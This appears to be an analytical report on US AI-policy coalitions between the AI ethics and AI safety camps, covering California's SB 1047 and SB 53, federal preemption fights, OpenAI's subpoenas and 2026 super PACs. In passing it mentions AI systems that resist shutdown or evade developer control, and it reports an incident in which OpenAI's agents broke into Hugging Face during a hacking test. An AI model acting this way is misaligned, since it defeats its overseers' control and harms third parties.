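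The groups in SB 1047's coalition mostly acted separately, apart from the sponsors' campaign and a few shared letters. They wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but their concerns ranged from bioweapons to the treatment of women online.

### A "popular front" or an "unholy alliance"

The veto made safety advocates consider whether they needed more allies. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which is aligned with effective altruism, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". The term "popular front" recalls the alliances that communists, socialists and liberals formed against fascism in the 1930s. Wiblin's bill would have combined SB 1047 with measures for unions and actors and rules on disinformation and AI ethics.

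Dean Ball, who had helped write the most balanced poll on SB 1047, quoted the question the next day in his Hyperdimensional newsletter post *What Comes After SB 1047?* and hoped the answer would be no.

Ball objected to such a coalition partly because he expected it to push for rules on the uses of AI, which he thought would leave businesses filling in impact assessments for almost anything valuable. He also worried that the safety movement, which he saw as mostly optimistic about technology and sceptical of heavy state intervention, would lose those qualities in an "unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders". He wrote that the actors liked anything that hurt AI and that some of them did not even believe in catastrophic risk. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers or transparency.

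Ball conceded that the alliance might work. Alexander wrote that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never have accepted it. Socialists had accused safety advocates of exaggerating AI's power to benefit the companies selling it. Alexander thought this suspicion had gone away when they saw the advocates fight OpenAI, Google and Meta over SB 1047. He had taken the accusation for a routine insult, but now wondered whether it had been the main obstacle to an alliance.

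He also thought both sides had changed their minds about AI. Some safety advocates had begun to worry about less remote dangers, such as bioterrorism and inequality, as AI's abilities became clearer. Some people on the left had stopped dismissing AI as hype. Nathan Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, wrote that using the tools had persuaded him they were powerful.

In response to Ball's offer of smaller bills, Alexander said that SB 1047 had already been the compromise. Its supporters had weakened it repeatedly, and the big companies had opposed it anyway. He thought safety advocates should compare what Ball and the socialists could each offer and take the better deal.

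Most of Alexander's evidence concerns socialists rather than ethics researchers. He was impressed that Jacobin, another socialist magazine, had described the fight as "capitalism versus humanity", but he admitted that the article's author, Garrison Lovely, was an effective altruist. After the veto, Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the outcome to an industry that did not want to be liable for harm. A reader could agree with this and still think an AI catastrophe very unlikely. Nor had the distrust eased everywhere. Alex Hanna of DAIR had complained that SB 1047 got too much attention.

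There is some evidence of practical cooperation. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* encouraged readers to share posts about the veto from Hendrycks, as well as from Rob Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen and the progressive group Courage California.

The coalition also excluded people. On a Lawfare podcast with Ball, the law professor Kevin Frazier said the bill had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the safety community. A researcher who feared extinction but disliked the bill would fail that test, even though an actor who dismissed the risk of extinction could pass by supporting the bill.

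### SB 53: a weaker bill with broad support

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, had the sort of contents Ball had suggested and a coalition closer to Wiblin's. It dealt with transparency and whistleblowers, and by September 2025 Wiener had dropped its requirement for independent audits. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers had to publish how they managed catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if life was in imminent danger. The maximum penalty was $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft.

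An earlier version of SB 53 had passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0, whereas nine senators had voted against the final text of SB 1047. But SB 53 demanded much less of companies and followed recommendations from experts Newsom had appointed, so the wider support does not show that the coalition had become more powerful. Anthropic supported SB 53, but had said of SB 1047 only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

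Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, this time with the Secure AI Project, a safety group. The committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, three of them variants of Encode's name. About a dozen are from the safety camp, including the Future of Life Institute, the research group Redwood Research, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell directs.

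Perhaps three of the listed supporters belong to the ethics camp: the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the lobbying arm of TechEquity, and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance. Counting every privacy organisation would make it about five. Most of the other supporters were unions, parents' and youth groups, and small technology companies.

Some of the digital rights groups also wrote to Newsom together. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* names the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Tech Oversight California and the Center for Digital Democracy among the signatories. They argued that policymakers had failed to anticipate what social media would do. They wrote that companies were already putting their most advanced models into services used by millions of young people, so a law on those models would also protect the young. This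 argument reasonably connects frontier models with present harm, although the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 are far more extreme than most of what happens to teenagers online.

Other supporters gave different reasons. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Russell complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that Americans had to trust AI for the country "to win the AI race". None of the eight supporters in the release mentioned discrimination.

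The ethics camp and the unions got something from SB 53, which revived the plan for CalCompute. Labour organisations would have three of the 14 seats on the body designing it, and groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates would have another three. But as in SB 1047, the project depended on the legislature funding it.

Organisations mainly acted separately on SB 53, since they usually get on a committee's list by registering their own positions. The sponsors again ran the joint campaign, and again none of them was an ethics group.

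### The moratorium

In the summer of 2025, ethics groups such as the AI Now Institute and safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute opposed the same provision in a budget bill, which the House had passed in May. The provision would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. It threatened Colorado's law on discrimination as well as any state law on frontier models, so opponents did not have to agree on which harms mattered more.

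The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but that margin overstates the groups' victory. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a weaker version with him but withdrew her support, saying it did not protect children and creative workers well enough. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties also objected, many of them because they wanted to defend their states' right to make laws.

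The two camps acted separately against the same bill, and neither can take most of the credit. Still, they agreed more easily here than in any other case, because the moratorium's opponents only had to want some state law on AI and could postpone the argument over which one.

### The declaration of March 2026

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is more interesting because agreeing on a text is harder. Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, helped coordinate it, according to an AFP report in TAG24, *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The declaration sets out more than 30 principles on subjects from human control to corporate liability. The main signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* include Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, Trump's former strategist Steve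 Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck.

Bengio and Russell signed from the safety camp. The most important signature from the ethics side is that of Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. In 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" had responded to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter with a hostile statement. Three years later Whittaker, one of the ethics camp's best-known figures, signed a declaration that the same institute had helped to organise.

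The declaration she signed contains the safety camp's most ambitious demand, a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It also opposes systems that can replicate themselves or resist being shut down. A signatory need not believe that such systems are close, since someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy loses nothing by banning it. But in 2023 the ethics camp had objected to giving such fears any attention.

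Some of the principles are close to the ethics camp's demands. The signatories oppose AI monopolies and want people to be able to delete their personal data from training sets. They also want democratic support for decisions about how AI changes work. But the text does not mention discrimination or the use of AI by police and employers, which may be why Whittaker and Bannon could both sign it. Much of the text is about family, childhood and faith, which matter to the parents' and religious groups that signed.

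The institute was also spending $8 million on an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human", and the shared declaration's website directs visitors to the campaign's mailing list. But TAG24 describes the campaign as the institute's own, so the signatures on the declaration do not show that Public Citizen or Whittaker helped run the campaign.

### How much of the ethics camp joined

Sorting these coalitions by camp takes some judgement. The table lists the main participants and classes unions, parents' groups and religious bodies as neither ethics nor safety groups, even when they complained about present harms. An actors' union can object to stolen likenesses, for example, without being an AI ethics group. Encode is also classed as neither because it began as a youth group, although it often made the safety camp's arguments.

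| Case | Ethics camp | Safety camp | Neither | Type of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Center for AI and Digital Policy | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, SAG-AFTRA and other unions, NOW, Fund Her, ParentsTogether Action | Mostly separate action, around a joint campaign by the sponsors |
| SB 53, 2025 | Center for AI and Digital Policy, TechEquity Action, Oakland Privacy | Secure AI Project, Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, Center for Human-Compatible AI | Encode, Economic Security California Action, unions, parents' groups, Common Sense Media, Anthropic | Mostly separate action, around a joint campaign by the sponsors |
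| Moratorium, 2025 | AI Now Institute | Future of Life Institute | Senators, governors, state attorneys general | Separate action |
| Declaration, 2026 | Whittaker, TechEquity, Center for AI and Digital Policy | Future of Life Institute, Bengio, Russell, the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI | Public Citizen, SAG-AFTRA, American Federation of Teachers, Congress of Christian Leaders, Bannon, Beck | Shared letter |

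TechEquity is probably the best single example for the view that the camps became allies. In 2024 it lobbied for the discrimination bill, AB 2930, and one of its staff welcomed the passage of SB 1047. A year later its lobbying arm supported SB 53, and in 2026 the organisation and its founder, Catherine Bracy, signed the declaration. The Center for AI and Digital Policy was just as consistent, and neither group had to give up its own subjects to support safety bills.

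Some of the other partners stayed too. Encode and the Economic Security Project, both from the SB 1047 campaign, signed the declaration, as did SAG-AFTRA. Nunes also signed, but for a different foundation, and NOW is not among the organisations listed.

The length of the declaration's list of signatories is weak evidence of an alliance, because anyone could sign. The list includes the San Joaquin River Club and a travel website, and some names appear twice. More than a dozen of the individual signatories work for the Future of Life Institute.

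DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, did most to define the ethics camp in 2023, but none of them appears on the SB 53 list or the declaration's list of organisations. Their absence from the SB 53 list means little, since a national research group may have no reason to take a position on a Californian bill. Their absence from the declaration is more significant, because it was about AI in general and open to everyone. They may have distrusted the Future of Life Institute or not wanted to sign beside Bannon.

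## The view that the two camps still want different things

DAIR and the AI Now Institute did not sign the 2026 declaration, although safety groups and several of their critics did. On a more sceptical view of the alliance, the two camps shared opponents but still disagreed about what an AI law should do. They could oppose the 2025 moratorium together without agreeing on a single law. The disagreement would matter once somebody offered one camp what it wanted and asked the other for concessions, as a federal bill in 2026 came close to doing.

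### Supporters of regulation who opposed SB 1047

In August 2024, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, which trains open models, asked Wiener to change SB 1047. In their letter, which Mozilla (2024) published, they called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and praised the plan for CalCompute, but they thought the bill needed changes to its "fundamental structure".

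The three organisations defended open source partly on safety grounds. When a model is open, researchers, regulators and campaign groups can test it themselves and don't have to trust its maker. They argued that this protects civil rights as well as security, and that a law discouraging open release would remove one of the best checks on AI. They also thought the bill defined open source too narrowly, because many developers release models with some legal or technical limits on their use.

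They wanted the law to assign each party duties according to what it could do to cause or prevent harm. They pointed out that the maker of a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will write a ransom note with it. This is a good argument about ordinary crime but fits SB 1047 less well. A word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, whereas the bill was about models that materially helped someone cause mass casualties. The bill also excluded information that people could easily get elsewhere.

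The letter was dated 8 August. A week later, Wiener's biggest amendments removed two things it had criticised, the phrase "reasonable assurance" and the planned Frontier Model Division. Mozilla still opposed the bill after it passed. It feared that officials would not raise the computing threshold as AI proved safe, so that the law would eventually cover start-ups and universities. This objection was weaker against the final text, because a model also had to cost over $100 million to train to be covered.

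Mozilla's introduction to the letter described the harms in the bill as "as of now theoretical". Hugging Face and EleutherAI did not sign that introduction. The description was fair in 2024, though a law meant to prevent a disaster has to come before the disaster. It became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now, a safety group, mentioned the break-in that month while arguing for federal rules, in a statement that Lori Trahan's office published in *What They’re Saying*. The break-in was nothing like the catastrophes SB 1047 described, but AI systems had done damage their developer did not intend.

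Mozilla only partly represents the ethics camp. It cares about bias and concentrated corporate power, but its main interest in this dispute was open source, and Bristow and colleagues had counted open-source developers as a group outside both camps. In July 2026, Mozilla and Hugging Face joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir in an alliance to build open tools for AI security, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Still, the letter shows that someone could want AI regulated and think SB 1047 was the wrong law.

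The ethics camp's best-known members said much less about the bill. Alex Hanna of DAIR complained about the attention it received. AI Now and Timnit Gebru do not appear on either side in the main news stories or the coalition letters. A research group in New York may have had no reason to take a position on a Californian bill, so their absence isn't evidence of either opposition or support.

### AI Now's case against talk of general intelligence

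The AI Now Institute set out its disagreement with the safety camp a year later, in a report that was not about SB 1047. The disagreement was over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The report's chapter *AI's False Gods* (2025) calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments".

AI Now argues that AI companies keep announcing AGI is close, though nobody agrees on what it is or how to recognise it. One definition, from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, is a system that can create $100 billion in profits. AI Now says a goal this vague and grand can justify almost any expense or harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about the energy AI uses by saying AGI offered the best chance of solving climate change. In AI Now's account, the promise of AGI also keeps investors paying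 for larger data centres, gives governments an excuse not to deal with what AI is doing now, and distracts people from the faults of systems already on sale.

AI Now thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect. They make AI look all-powerful, which helps to sell it, and they encourage the idea that America must keep a dangerous technology from China. They also reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down.

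Someone who accepts this argument has reason to reject both sides of "safety versus innovation". Both focus on larger models, which the innovation side assumes are progress and the safety side assumes are the main thing to worry about. Either way, the public debate is about what a few companies might build next, and the people who understand those models become the experts on everything else. A politician who offers safer or faster frontier models has not answered the question AI Now would rather ask, which is whether a hospital or school should use an AI system at all. AI Now would let nurses and parents help decide that.

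The argument is strongest on who gains from talk of AGI and weakest on what AI can do. AI Now argued that AGI was not close by citing a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. That was reasonable evidence in 2025, but it was a forecast, and models have improved a great deal since. If the forecast is wrong, AI Now's questions about power might become more urgent, because a system that could replace most workers would give its owners far more power over them.

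Safety researchers accused of helping the industry with their warnings can reply that a warning can be useful to a company and still be true. They can also point out that Google, Meta and OpenAI fought a California law based on those warnings. AI Now could answer that companies like the warnings but dislike the law, and OpenAI's record since 2023 supports this. But if so, the laws the safety camp supports still threaten the companies.

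The laws also don't depend on AGI. The 2026 federal bill defines catastrophic risk by specific events, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Someone who believes AGI is marketing could still want companies to test for these risks.

### The federal bill of 2026

The bill was H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It offered the safety camp more than any state had. According to the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), its duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers:

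- **All of these developers** would have to report serious safety incidents and publish an account of each new model's abilities and risks.
- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

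A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed.

In return, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The bill would leave states free to apply four other kinds of law:

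- general laws that do not single out AI developers
- rules for those who use AI or put it into service, including civil rights, privacy and consumer protection law
- laws that protect minors
- rules for the state government's own purchase and use of AI

So the main losses under the federal law would be the safety camp's own victories in the states. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the statutes the clause was aimed at: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all regulate frontier models. Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in hiring would almost certainly survive, because it regulates employers. Rules on how health insurers use AI should survive for the same reason.

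The ethics camp would still have some reason to worry about the wording. The clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the examples that follow are mostly extreme, but the phrase isn't limited to catastrophes. The clause also protects anyone who builds an AI model, including small companies with no duties under the federal bill. If a state required makers of hiring software to report cases in which the software had discriminated, a company could argue that the federal law cancelled this rule, although a court might well disagree. The ethics camp could also worry about what the bill leaves out. An employer could use a model that had passed every federal check to screen out applicants unfairly, and only other laws would prevent this.

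### Three versions of preemption

Much of the opposition that people associate with H.R. 9925 was to an earlier discussion draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. They later divided it into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act came from the draft's safety provisions, with a rewritten clause on state law.

| Version | What states would lose | What states would keep | Duration |
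|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws specifically on developing AI models | General laws and rules on AI in use | Three years, unless Congress renewed it |
| H.R. 9925, July | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | The four kinds of law listed above, and anything else outside those three areas | No time limit |
| Trahan's outline, November | Frontier rules weaker than the federal ones | Frontier rules that are more protective | Full text not released by 29 November |

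The June draft was a bigger threat to the ethics camp. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites Trahan's office as saying the draft would have covered California's AB 2013, on disclosure of training data, and parts of the state's law on watermarking AI content. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors had supported both disclosure and watermarking in 2023. Neither law seems to fall within the three areas in H.R. 9925.

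More than 130 groups signed a letter that Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised against the June draft. The signatories included Public Citizen, Common Cause, the Consumer Federation of America and the service workers' union SEIU. The Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* quotes their objection to freezing the states' work for three years. That freeze was in the draft but is not in section 9 of H.R. 9925. The letter therefore doesn't show that these groups opposed H.R. 9925, though some may have.

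The reasons its organisers gave are still useful evidence. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress listed pornographic deepfakes of women, automated decisions about health and jobs, and chatbots that had pushed minors towards suicide. Safety groups attacked the same draft, but when they discussed its replacement, they talked mostly about audits and incident reports. McGlynn exaggerated when he called the draft a ban on the only legal safeguards against these harms, because it would have kept state rules on how people use AI.

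The versions were easy to confuse. At the Washington panel in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year limit on state laws in what Keith calls the "Frontier AI Act", saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He apparently had the June draft in mind. H.R. 9925 was narrower than that draft, but its limit on the states had no end date.

### Who would give up state laws

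Safety groups mostly treated preemption as negotiable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, took the hardest line. In June, Carson told Roll Call (2026) that the draft's preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it turned the minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. The group also paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state. Its July statement on H.R. 9925 was titled *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

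Others were closer to accepting the trade. Nathan Calvin, who had explained SB 1047's amendments for one of its sponsors in 2024 and now worked for Encode, said H.R. 9925 was "very much a step in the right direction", although important issues remained. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, thought it was the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. That condition was sensible because large developers would have had up to a year to publish their safety plans, while the clause limiting the states had no such delay. Some companies might have been free of both sets of rules for months.

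These comments come from a press release in which Trahan's office chose whom to quote, so they make support look more solid than it was. The choice is still informative, because the nine organisations quoted were mostly think tanks and groups that work on frontier AI, and none was a union or a civil rights group.

Unions and civil rights groups had explained their fears before either text existed. At an April discussion covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026), Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO labour federation's Tech Institute said every level of government needed to protect workers from harmful AI. She worried about unfair automated management and the loss of privacy and civil rights. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said the public wanted regulation. In June, the AFL-CIO was among the draft's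 critics, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). These groups had less to gain from trading state power for a federal frontier standard, because a better audit of OpenAI would do little for a warehouse worker managed by an algorithm.

Not every consumer group saw it this way. Public Knowledge, which works on technology and consumer rights, opposed the June draft because one clause would have kept states from passing even light transparency rules. The group changed its mind after the sponsors narrowed that clause. An *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office quotes the group's lawyer Nicholas Garcia calling H.R. 9925 "the best proposal (so far)" for binding rules on frontier models. This counts against the idea that the camps want incompatible things, since at least one group outside the safety camp was willing to support a safety law once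 it stopped threatening other protections.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) was more sceptical of preemption. Its director, Alan Butler, argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that the states had led on privacy and online safety while Congress had failed to agree. He distinguished the new proposals from the federal privacy law discussed earlier, which would have left states free to legislate on other subjects. H.R. 9925 looks rather like that earlier approach, but EPIC does not seem to have taken a public position on it. At the December panel, Butler said Congress should match the strongest protections that states had passed. He thought that if the federal law were strong enough, the ordinary rule that a state law gives way when it directly conflicts with a federal one would settle the remaining disputes.

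On 19 November, Trahan proposed what she called "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. The federal law would set a minimum, and more protective state laws would stand. Public Citizen had asked for this a year earlier, when Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quoted its demand for national protections as "a regulatory floor". Under this approach, safety groups could get federal audits without losing stronger state laws. But somebody would have to decide which law was more protective. A judge would have trouble comparing the federal rule with a state law that required audits twice as often but let companies choose friendlier auditors.

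PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association suggested another division three days later. The federal government would oversee national and international risks, and states would govern the use of AI in areas they already regulated. This would leave most of the safety camp's concerns to the federal government and most of the ethics camp's to the states. If Congress drew the boundary carefully, the two camps could still want different laws without getting in each other's way.

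### Whether the researchers work together

Negotiations over a bill mostly involve lobbyists and lawyers, who may cooperate more or less than the researchers in their camps. *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller's 2025 study of who writes papers with whom, provides better evidence about the researchers. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. They mapped the authors in a network that links people who have written a paper together.

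More than 80% of the collaborations were within one field. The links between the fields depended on very few people, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of those links. When Roytburg and Miller removed a few of these people from the network, the two fields became much more separate.

The 80% figure needs to be compared with what chance would produce. If authors chose partners at random, about half of all collaborations would be within a single field if the fields were the same size, and 68% would be if one field had four-fifths of the authors. One field would have to be about eight times the size of the other to produce 80% by chance. Some separation is also normal, because researchers tend to work with people who share their methods, and specialists can respect each other without writing a paper together.

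The finding about go-betweens is more worrying for anyone who hopes for an alliance, since a few people changing jobs could end much of the contact between the fields. It also fits Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that most papers ignored the other field and very few attacked it. But conference papers are a poor guide to politics. TechEquity could support both a discrimination bill and a frontier safety bill without its staff co-writing any papers.

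## Whether industry stands on one side

The safety-versus-innovation frame puts the companies that build AI on the side of innovation and their critics on the side of safety. The fight over SB 1047 mostly fit this frame, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. But Anthropic, which competes with them, offered to support it if Wiener amended it. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building frontier models, said that California should probably pass the bill.

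A year later, Anthropic supported SB 53 outright. OpenAI's position is harder to describe. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office during the negotiations, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the main requirements.

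OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Kwon and Calvin could both be right, because a company can decline to oppose a bill and still ask for a change that would exempt it from most of the bill's requirements.

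Both companies were friendlier to the second bill, SB 53, than to the first, but SB 53 required much less. Their support for it is therefore weaker evidence that they had changed their minds. This doesn't prove that either company was insincere, since a less demanding law can also be a better one.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while legislators were still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Encode, which had three full-time employees, received one too. Musk was suing OpenAI and challenging its plan to restructure and loosen its non-profit parent's control. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company.

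OpenAI's demands went well beyond Musk. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI's conduct, reproduces the list that Kwon himself published. OpenAI asked for all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53, and for the names of everyone who had funded the group. Kwon replied that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, disagreed, saying that Encode wasn't a party to the lawsuit and that its brief had already disclosed its funding. Page had since worked with several of OpenAI's critics, so he was hardly neutral, but the published list supports his account of how much OpenAI asked for.

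Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation. Some people at OpenAI were also uncomfortable. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

The recipients don't sort neatly into camps:

- Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, lists the Future of Life Institute, from the safety camp, and the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder was its only employee.
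- The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* adds the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).
- Page named LASST, a legal advocacy group, and Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses in general.
- The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) adds the San Francisco Foundation. It belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that civil rights groups, labour advocates and others set up.

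DAIR and the AI Now Institute aren't among the named recipients. Most of the recipients objected to OpenAI's restructuring because they thought it would hand charitable assets to a private company. The ethics camp has made such complaints about corporate power for years, but many of the people making this one came from the safety camp.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in a conservative outlet, gives a standard example. It argues that the airlines captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

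In Paris, Vance had made the charge against an unnamed "massive incumbent". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made it against Anthropic in October 2025, accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article about Sacks, also quotes remarks he made in May 2025. He called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but thought Anthropic was exaggerating them for a purpose.

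By August 2026 Sacks had a more specific complaint, that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted an AI version of FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He predicted that developers would have to queue for tests before every release. He called this "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences, and said that China would win as a result.

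This is a reasonable worry about delay, but not obviously one about regulatory capture, because Anthropic's models would have to wait in the queue too. The queue would help large companies only if they could get through it faster or better withstand the delay.

The Townhall column has a stronger argument, that audits burden start-ups most, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does and so falls hardest on whoever sells the most. The column points out that Amodei was asking Congress for transparency and audits, and that his essay did not mention product liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted liability as well, and that strict European liability rules were due to start on 9 December.

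SB 1047's supporters defended liability in 2024. Oddly, two years later, one of the best-known opponents of AI regulation recommended liability as the alternative to regulation.

#### What the companies' conduct shows

The biggest companies fought SB 1047, though they would be expected to support it if safety rules simply helped incumbents. The bill got a more favourable response from Anthropic, which was smaller than its main rivals at the time, and from Musk, whose AI company was a late entrant. The thresholds in SB 1047 and SB 53 also mostly excluded the small companies that regulatory capture is supposed to hurt.

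The Townhall column names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. But by the column's own figures, Meta made over $60 billion in profit in the previous year, while Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, so Meta could pay for an audit far more easily. Meta has more reason to worry about the open models it has released, because an approval system that blamed developers for later misuse might cost it a good deal. That risk would come from releasing models openly, and Meta's size wouldn't protect it.

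Someone who believes the charge can say that companies support the rules they can control and fight the rest. That may well be true, and OpenAI's letter about SB 53 fits it. But both support and opposition would then count as evidence of capture, so it is hard to imagine what evidence could clear a company.

The part of the charge that deserves the most attention concerns who tests AI models. Sacks said that METR, a non-profit that does this testing, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall notes that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund groups that campaign for AI safety. Both men funded work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so their donations are poor evidence that anyone invented fears about AI to help their investment. The donations are still a good reason for Congress to ask who funds an evaluator before relying on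 its findings.

### Two sets of super PACs

In 2026 the companies' disagreements moved into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. Most of its early money came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the network planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates of either party who favoured a single national approach to AI regulation. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 tactics, which included advertisements about issues that mattered to local voters, such as immigration, even if the advertisements never mentioned the industry.

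The network had one arm for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit that could run advertisements on political issues without disclosing its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

Its main opponent, Public First, also relied largely on industry money. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran it with Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised came from Anthropic. Meta stayed out of this contest and planned to spend $65 million on state races through two groups of its own.

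#### The Bores race

Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, as a warning to other politicians. It spent over $8 million against him in the June primary, partly on advertisements that attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. Public First spent $15 million on Bores's side, according to NDTV Profit.

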